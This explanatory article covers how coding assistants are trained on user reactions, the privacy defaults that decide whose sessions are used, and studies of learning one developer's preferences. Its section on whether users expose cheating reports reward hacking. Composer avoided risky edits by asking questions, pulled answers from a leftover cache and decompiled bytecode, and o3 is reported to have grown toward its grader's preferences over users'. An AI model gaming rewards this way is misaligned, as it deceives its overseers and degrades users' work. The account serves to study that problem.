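The April release got developers to accept many more suggestions. The other two releases mainly reduced unwanted suggestions, and developers accepted slightly fewer in total with the November model. Whether that model was better depends on how much a developer dislikes interruptions. Some developers told GitHub that the feature was too eager, while others wanted it to jump in constantly, a disagreement GitHub compares to the old argument over tabs and spaces. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

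### What the gains measure

The A/B tests are good evidence that users reacted better to the new models, but weaker evidence that the code improved, because the companies report the measures they were trying to raise, or closely related ones. Tab's reward was designed around its acceptance rate. Composer's reward and two of its three published results came from users' responses. GitHub would not have released its models if they had done badly on its chosen measures. Independent evidence would include blind reviews of the code, counts of later bugs, or the time developers needed to change the code months afterwards. Without such evidence, a rise in the share of edits that persist could also mean that the edits had become more tedious to correct.

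Small gains can still be valuable to a company with so many users, and Cursor can repeat its cycle several times a day. The gains might accumulate or soon level off. Jackson and colleagues chart Composer's training score over successive versions, but the chart can't show which will happen, because training is designed to raise that score.

None of these systems learns one developer's taste, because the reactions adjust weights that everybody shares. The model may continue a naming style from the surrounding code, but in an empty project it has no information about that developer's preferences unless the developer supplies it, for example in a rule file.

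Both companies say they are exploring narrower adaptation. GitHub is considering a version of next edit suggestions that becomes more or less assertive depending on how each developer responds. This would personalise the timing of suggestions more than their content, and a simple setting might achieve much of the same effect. In Tab's formula, for example, a developer who hates interruptions could have a threshold of 60% instead of 25%. Cursor is looking at tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would mostly teach it their conventions.

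### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that training on live users has a built-in defence against reward hacking. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. The team reasons that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. They therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them improve the training.

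It is difficult to make the reward capture what users want. Under Composer's reward, asking questions to avoid risky edits was a successful strategy, which Cursor discovered by monitoring how often the model made edits. Monitoring also works without users. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a codebase. Composer once recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode (the machine-readable form of a program) to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

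Users provide a useful check on failures they can see. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code remains in the project after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. If a user pastes in an error report, the agent has almost certainly failed. Heule and Katz also treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, but users will move on just as readily when they haven't noticed a flaw.

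Two versions of a login page can look identical even though one stores passwords unsafely. If users keep both versions equally often, training on their reactions will not favour the safe one. If the safe version also needs an extra setup step, and some users complain about it, training will favour the unsafe one. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, users kept more of the vibe-coded work even though it had more vulnerabilities, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

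Waiting longer before measuring how much code survives would catch some hidden flaws, but training needs fresh data. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour. If a flaw is found after three weeks, Cursor could already have released 100 newer versions. Cursor could still use the later data to check its reward, by testing whether versions that earned more reward needed fewer repairs.

A more capable model may also learn to take the grader itself into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that as OpenAI's o3 went through a training run without safety training, it increasingly followed the coding style it believed its grader preferred over the one it believed users or developers preferred.

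### Whose sessions the companies use

Default privacy settings have a large influence on whose reactions are used for training. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode, but may train on the codebase, prompts and editor actions of those who turn it off. Martisiute (2026), who allowed training by accident, writes in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that individuals choose a setting when they create an account. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off. A user in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes Cursor's security page as stating that more than half of all users had Privacy Mode on.

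GitHub built its first models from public code and hand-written samples, then added sessions from Microsoft employees, which it says raised acceptance rates in several languages. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would also train on sessions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data can include the suggestions a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on private repositories in storage, but it may use private code that Copilot processes during a session. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

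These rules largely exclude people who work for companies, probably on larger codebases with more established conventions, from both samples. GitHub's sample includes Microsoft's employees, but their habits partly reflect the rules of one employer. Suppose company developers and individual developers are equally numerous, and 70% of the first group but only 30% of the second want detailed error handling. Half of all developers would then want it. If the training data came only from individuals, the model would learn that most developers don't want it, and company developers would get the same model.

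Opting out also takes some knowledge and effort, so people who do it may be more experienced than average. A company could check whether this matters, without storing any code, by comparing acceptance rates between people who share their sessions and people who don't. If a new model helped the first group much more than the second, the training sample would be a poor guide to what the second group wanted.

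An opt-in rule would produce a different bias. According to an update to its terms, the code editor Zed stores a conversation only if the user rates it. People are probably most likely to rate a conversation that pleased or annoyed them. An opt-out rule gives a larger and more varied sample, but some people in it will not know they are taking part.

Developers may also change their minds about sharing. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, then a separate coding agent from SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete all uploaded user data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the agent in their home directory and saw it upload their password database. He also quotes the company's statement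 that it had kept data by default during the early beta and had now changed that default.

By then Cursor and SpaceXAI were already working together. In its May post on Composer 2.5, Cursor mentioned training a much larger model with the two companies' combined data but did not specify what the data included. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first jointly trained model in July. Someone who had turned off Privacy Mode to help a small company improve its editor might not have expected their sessions to contribute to such a model. If the most security-conscious users turn Privacy Mode back on, Cursor will lose the reactions of the people most likely to notice an unsafe login page.

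## Experiments on learning one developer's preferences

A preference store is meant for one developer, unlike the models that Cursor and GitHub train on all their users' reactions. It works like a rule file, except that a program extracts the rules from the developer's corrections and shows them to the agent before later tasks.

### From a correction to a rule

Suppose a developer tells an agent to use pnpm "here" instead of npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages. The program first has to recognise this as a correction rather than an ordinary request. It then has to decide whether the correction should last and where it applies, since "here" could mean this command, this project or every JavaScript project. Next it writes a rule, such as "in this project, install packages with pnpm". When a later task begins, it retrieves the rules that seem relevant and adds them to the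 agent's instructions. If the developer then asks for a different tool, the program has to work out whether the new instruction replaces the rule, adds an exception or applies only to the current task.

Learning such rules from edits goes back to Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on writing assistants. Their method, CIPHER, stores a short description of the user's preference with each document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and writes a draft to match. If the user barely edits the draft, CIPHER keeps the merged description; otherwise, it uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the edits and stores that instead. Because it looks up similar documents, it can learn that somebody writes informally to friends and formally to their boss.

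Over 200 rounds of summarising and 200 of writing emails, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than drafts from the methods Gao and colleagues compared it with. But GPT-4 played the user, following a written preference for each kind of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages. Every preference was therefore easy to put into words, which favours a method that stores preferences as text. The results are weak evidence of how well CIPHER would work for people like Moussa, who can hardly explain his choices about what to keep.

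Awais's Command Code is a commercial product that stores developers' coding preferences. According to *Taste*, the company's description of the feature, it learns by observing how developers write, review and merge code. Developers can upload the preferences learned in one project and download them into another with a single command. The company calls the system a "meta neuro-symbolic AI model with continuous reinforcement learning", which is too vague to show whether any weights change. It also claims "10x faster coding, 2x faster code reviews, 5x fewer bugs". It cites no evaluation for these figures and does not say what it compared, so they are not evidence that the product works.

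A public directory, prompts.chat's *Coding Taste Profiles*, lists 143 files in a similar format, with a confidence score after each rule. In these files, "taste" covers many kinds of rule. One file about logging, for example, has rules never to log passwords (confidence 0.95), to use only four severity levels (0.80) and to keep debugging logs for seven days (0.70). Nearly every competent developer would agree with the first rule, while the others look more like conventions. If stores learned from real developers contain a similar mixture, one developer's file could be quite useful to another.

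### Whose rules help

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested this by giving agents a developer's own rules, those of another developer chosen at random, rules pooled from all the developers, or no rules. They started with 8,866 of the sessions that Entire's tool had logged for SWE-chat. They could not repeat most of these, often because files or the original state of the code were missing, and some contained no real edits. That left 206 sessions from 13 developers.

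For each developer, Huang and colleagues used about 80% of the sessions to write the rules and the rest to test them. A simple program searched the developer's messages for habits, such as how they corrected the agent or whether they asked for tests. A language model then compared the draft rules with the sessions and kept the rules supported by messages from at least two sessions. The resulting skills had 14 rules on average, and the pooled skill had 25.

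In each test, the agent received the project as it was before the original session, along with the developer's first request. A language model played the developer, using a summary of everything the real developer had asked for. After each of the agent's replies, the simulated developer either requested something still missing or ended the session. Another model scored the work from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues repeated this for five random splits of the sessions, giving 210 replays for each set of rules.

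| Rules the agent had | Score | Simulated developer asked for more | Agent reported successful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.76% | 43.1% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | 30.95% | 58.9% |
| A random other developer's | 67.75 | 27.62% | 54.1% |
| Pooled across developers | 68.38 | 30.00% | 57.4% |

The developer's own rules did no better than another developer's. Only the pooled rules were significantly better than no rules. That result is less certain than it looks because the five splits reuse the same 206 sessions. Leaving the developer's own sessions out of the pool lowered the score by only 0.01 points. An appendix to the paper reports a smaller gain for the developer's own rules, from 65.02 to 65.99, and does not explain the discrepancy.

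All three sets of rules made agents test their work more, which is probably why the rules helped. Agents with rules ran 0.86 to 0.97 groups of test commands per session, compared with 0.56 for an agent without rules. Advice to test one's changes is useful whoever it came from. However, the agents with rules also used 18% to 46% more tokens.

The table covers one pairing of a model that wrote the rules with a model that did the work. Huang and colleagues tried eight such pairings, and the developer's own rules raised the average score in six of them. The changes ranged from −1.88 to +3.27 points, and only one was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the rules had no effect and the eight tests were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The simulated developer asked for further work less often in four pairings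 and more often in the other four.

Personal rules did much better when the developer had done similar work before. On the 12 test tasks with at least six related past sessions, the developer's own rules scored 10.17 points above no rules, 8.92 above a stranger's and 5.67 above the pooled rules. On the other 30 tasks, the pooled rules scored about 5.5 points above the developer's own. Huang and colleagues conclude that personalisation needs enough relevant history. That is plausible, but these figures come from only one of the five splits, and a few unusual scores could change an average over 12 tasks. Developers with many related sessions were probably also returning to the same project, so their rules may have captured its conventions, as Calçado would expect.

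The experiment was not a good test of taste. Huang and colleagues told the rule-refining model not to prescribe tools or assume that future work would use the same frameworks, so a rule about pnpm should not have survived. They also left personal style preferences out of the summary that guided the simulated developer and the scoring, so an agent that named every variable as the developer liked would have gained almost nothing. The rules seem to have been fairly accurate. Two students compared 91 of them with the developers' sessions, and each found at least weak support for about 87%.

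A developer's history can also help an agent interpret ambiguous requests. If a developer asks an agent to "normalise" some data, they may want it rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of synthetic users who each always leave out the same kinds of information. The tasks are short programming exercises with automated tests. A model gets the ambiguous request either alone or with five earlier sessions in which the same user's meaning became clear.

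Across 12 models, history raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points on average. The share solved within eight replies rose by only 6.8 points, so history mostly saved time. For three models, Xu and colleagues also gave the agent other users' sessions. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
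|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.5 gained nearly as much from strangers' sessions as from the user's own. Perhaps seeing any finished session led it to write code before asking questions, since without history it eventually solved 74.3% of the tasks but almost none in its first reply. GLM-5.2's results are the best evidence for a personal record, because it scored 12 points higher with the user's own history than with strangers' sessions. The comparison may understate the value of a personal record, because each synthetic user has two of six kinds of ambiguity, and two users picked at random share at least one about 60% of the time.

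However, these users never changed their habits, and each request had a correct interpretation that the tests could check. Learning what a user means by "normalise" is easier than learning which of two correct programs they would rather maintain.

### Knowing a preference and following it

An agent may have the right rule and still fail to follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TellOnce*, using one person's coding sessions over about two months. They found 142 cases in which they could match a correction to an agent action that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 preferences to check, and used the other 123 to build several kinds of store. The task prompts did not mention the preferences. The table shows how often six models followed them.

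| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Even when agents could see all the rules, they broke 45% of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then forgot it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Showing only the relevant rules made no real difference, so the agents were probably not overwhelmed by the number of rules. Adding checks to those rules led each model to follow nearly five more of the 29 preferences. The percentages might be quite different for another developer.

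The 29 preferences concern clean-up (such as deleting temporary files), workflow and stylistic conventions. None concerns elegance, which would be much harder to check. In a separate test with 31 clearly stated rules, Zhou and colleagues' system correctly declined to write checks for 19, because nothing it could observe would reliably show whether the agent had followed them. It produced fully validated checks for only eight of the other 12. The agent can still be given the remaining rules as text, but it may ignore them.

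One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows how a correction becomes a check. A developer writes, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." TellOnce first scans the message alone for signs of a lasting correction, then uses the recent conversation to work out what it refers to. The phrase "In this project" sets the scope. The system compares the requirement with its existing rules, finds it is new, and stores a rule that the reason for a workaround must survive an edit, although the wording may change.

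A program cannot test this rule by searching for a fixed phrase, so TellOnce writes instructions for an automatic judge. The instructions specify when the rule applies, what evidence the judge needs (the comment before the edit and the file afterwards) and what counts as a violation. TellOnce then generates three to nine examples. A separate model call labels them without being given the expected answers, and the judge must get every example right before the check is used.

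In a later task, the agent reads a file with a comment explaining that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. It edits the file, keeping the retry but deleting the comment. The judge reports a violation, and TellOnce asks the agent to revise the file. The agent can pass by restoring the explanation, even in different words. If TellOnce has no record of the original comment, the judge returns "unknown" and the agent continues. TellOnce requests at most three revisions per user message, and the agent can appeal against a judgement by providing evidence.

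Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole process on new tasks. Three simulated users first corrected agents during a learning phase. After that, the rules stayed fixed and the users gave no more corrections. In ClawArena, a benchmark in which agents work with changing files and information, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory violated at least one preference in 100% of its answers. The best competing memory system reduced this to 81.5%, and TellOnce reduced it to 39.2%. On travel planning, all three models tested had rates between 12.6% and 14.5% with TellOnce. The agents completed their tasks about as well as before.

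Much of this improvement came from well-written rules. On ClawArena, giving GPT-5.6 Sol TellOnce's rules as plain text reduced its violation rate from 100% to 58.7%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, got less than half of its improvement from the text. A developer with a capable agent and a carefully written rule file may therefore already have most of the benefit.

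Neither benchmark measures personal preferences in ordinary coding. Zhou and colleagues also tested TellOnce on SWE-Together, which uses real codebases, but there the simulated user helped the agent complete tasks instead of teaching it preferences. After 60 learning tasks, TellOnce raised the quality of first attempts at 49 new tasks from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After further conversation, the gains were 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol. These results suggest that feedback can carry over between coding tasks, but not that the code suited a particular developer better.

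### Simulated developers as a test method

Researchers use simulated developers because they cannot just replay the real developer's messages to a new agent. If the original agent committed its changes too early and the developer complained, that complaint would not apply to a new agent that waited. A simulated developer can respond to what the new agent did, but it has to object to the same things as the real developer.

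*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compares four designs for a simulated developer on 89 recorded sessions. The paper's own design lists what the real developer wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the developer to raise it. During a replay, the simulated developer mentions a wish only when its conditions hold. A language model rated how closely the simulated replies matched the real ones in content and style. The paper's design scored 53.2 out of 100, the best of the four, and 44.9 when it had to write three replies in a row.

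In another test, Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and another to avoid them. They then compared how much each agent achieved for the number of messages it needed. With their own simulated developer, the agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons. With the other three simulated developers, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is not clearly better than chance. A good preference store would also make an agent avoid what its developer dislikes, so it could appear to make no difference if tested with one of those three.

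One design follows a script based on the real developer's messages, so it had nothing suitable to send when the agent did something new. In 96.1% of its replays, it accepted the work or told the agent to continue at least once when it should have steered the agent. In 52.2% of replays, Kim and colleagues' own design asked for work that the real developer had never wanted. Sixteen users still found replays of their own sessions informative, and 14 changed how they ranked three agents after reading them.

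Huang and colleagues checked their simulated developer by comparing its follow-up requests with the real ones in 171 replays. The requests matched fully in 59.65% of cases, overlapped in 29.82% and had nothing in common in 10.53%. This comparison leaves out replays in which only one of the two made a request. The simulated developer also seems to have been easy to please. Depending on the pairing and the rules, it asked for more in only 11% to 37% of sessions, while real developers in the *SWE-chat* data pushed back in nearly half of all turns with Claude Code. The two measures differ, and newer agents may deserve fewer complaints, but the simulated developer also complains less because it never objects to style.

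Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real conversations. It made a correction in 95% of the cases where the researcher had made one, and made none in 94% of the others. But its corrections captured the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time.

Larger comparisons with real people come from outside coding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback on every aspect of quality. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

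These errors matter less when a study uses the same simulated user in every condition, as Huang and colleagues did, because a uniform bias cancels out. But if the simulated user prefers one agent's manner, the comparison is still skewed, and researchers may not notice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of tests for simulated users all failed to detect a simulated user that favoured a particular agent, even though its bias changed the agents' ranking.

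Real developers also change how they communicate during a conversation. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 20,859 sessions with a commercial assistant to model how developers switch between clear and vague descriptions, and between correct and mistaken theories about a bug. Its simulated developer might begin with a vague complaint, blame the wrong part of the program and give useful guidance only in the third message. This makes the test of bug fixing more realistic, but the simulated developer has no personal taste in code.

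### Outdated rules, overextended rules and bad habits

A store can make an agent worse if its rules are out of date, like a rule to use Meow after Awais had switched to Commander. *TEPA* (2026) describes a memory system that counts the evidence for and against each memory. If s observations support it and f conflict with it, the system estimates the chance that it still holds as:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

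After eight projects with Meow, the estimate for a rule to use it would be 90%. Two projects with Commander would lower the estimate only to 75%, and it would take eight to reach 50%. Giving old and new evidence equal weight therefore makes the estimate slow to reflect a change in the developer's preference. TEPA retires memories based on whether recent evidence still supports them, and the agent can retrieve only active memories.

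An agent may keep using a memory even after recognising that it is outdated. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with an old memory without explicitly contradicting it. Models often failed to apply updates they had recognised, and questions that assumed the old information was still true easily misled them. A request to "add another Meow command" might mislead a coding agent in the same way. *STALE* proposes resolving the conflict when the new information arrives, before the agent needs it.

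Deleting the old rule could also cause problems, because Awais may still have to repair a project that uses Meow. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, recommends marking old entries as superseded and recording when each one applied and who had the authority to set it. Many plain-text stores cannot do this. In a food-delivery example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent that kept a summary of a user's preferences crossed out a former liking for spicy food, while a system that searched old conversations for similar text could not demote outdated passages.

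The opposite mistake is to apply a rule too widely. A developer who says "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" has not expressed a lasting preference. TellOnce stores the scope, conditions and exceptions with each rule and ignores instructions meant for a single task. In a test of 192 instructions, it rejected all 48 that applied to one task and stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones. The other 24 did not make clear when they applied, and TellOnce correctly waited for more information in each case.

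Choosing the right rules becomes harder as a store grows. With 47 rules, Zhou and colleagues' system found 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and 84.8% of the rules it showed the agent were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%.

Huang and colleagues require each rule to have support from two sessions, which protects against one-off remarks, but both sessions could come from the same project. A rule against exceptions learned from Google's C++ code would then also apply to a developer's hobby projects. Command Code's feature for copying preferences between projects carries a similar risk. A store could reduce this risk by limiting each new rule to the project where it was learned until the developer makes the same correction in another project.

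Finally, an agent can repeat a developer's bad habits from its memory store. If a developer likes code that ignores errors because it looks tidy, an agent that learns this preference will get fewer complaints, but failures in the program will be harder to find. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent learns a convoluted workaround for a simple task and keeps using it because it is stored in memory.

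*Always-On Agents* describes letting agents change their own memories only when the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of a mistake. For bad habits, that evidence would have to come from tests, security scans or later repairs, because the agent learned the habit from the developer's approval. Huang and colleagues recommend letting developers inspect and correct the inferences stored about them. This would help a developer who ignores errors without noticing, but one who does it on purpose would probably keep the rule. An agent could still follow such a rule and warn the developer when doing so hides a failure.
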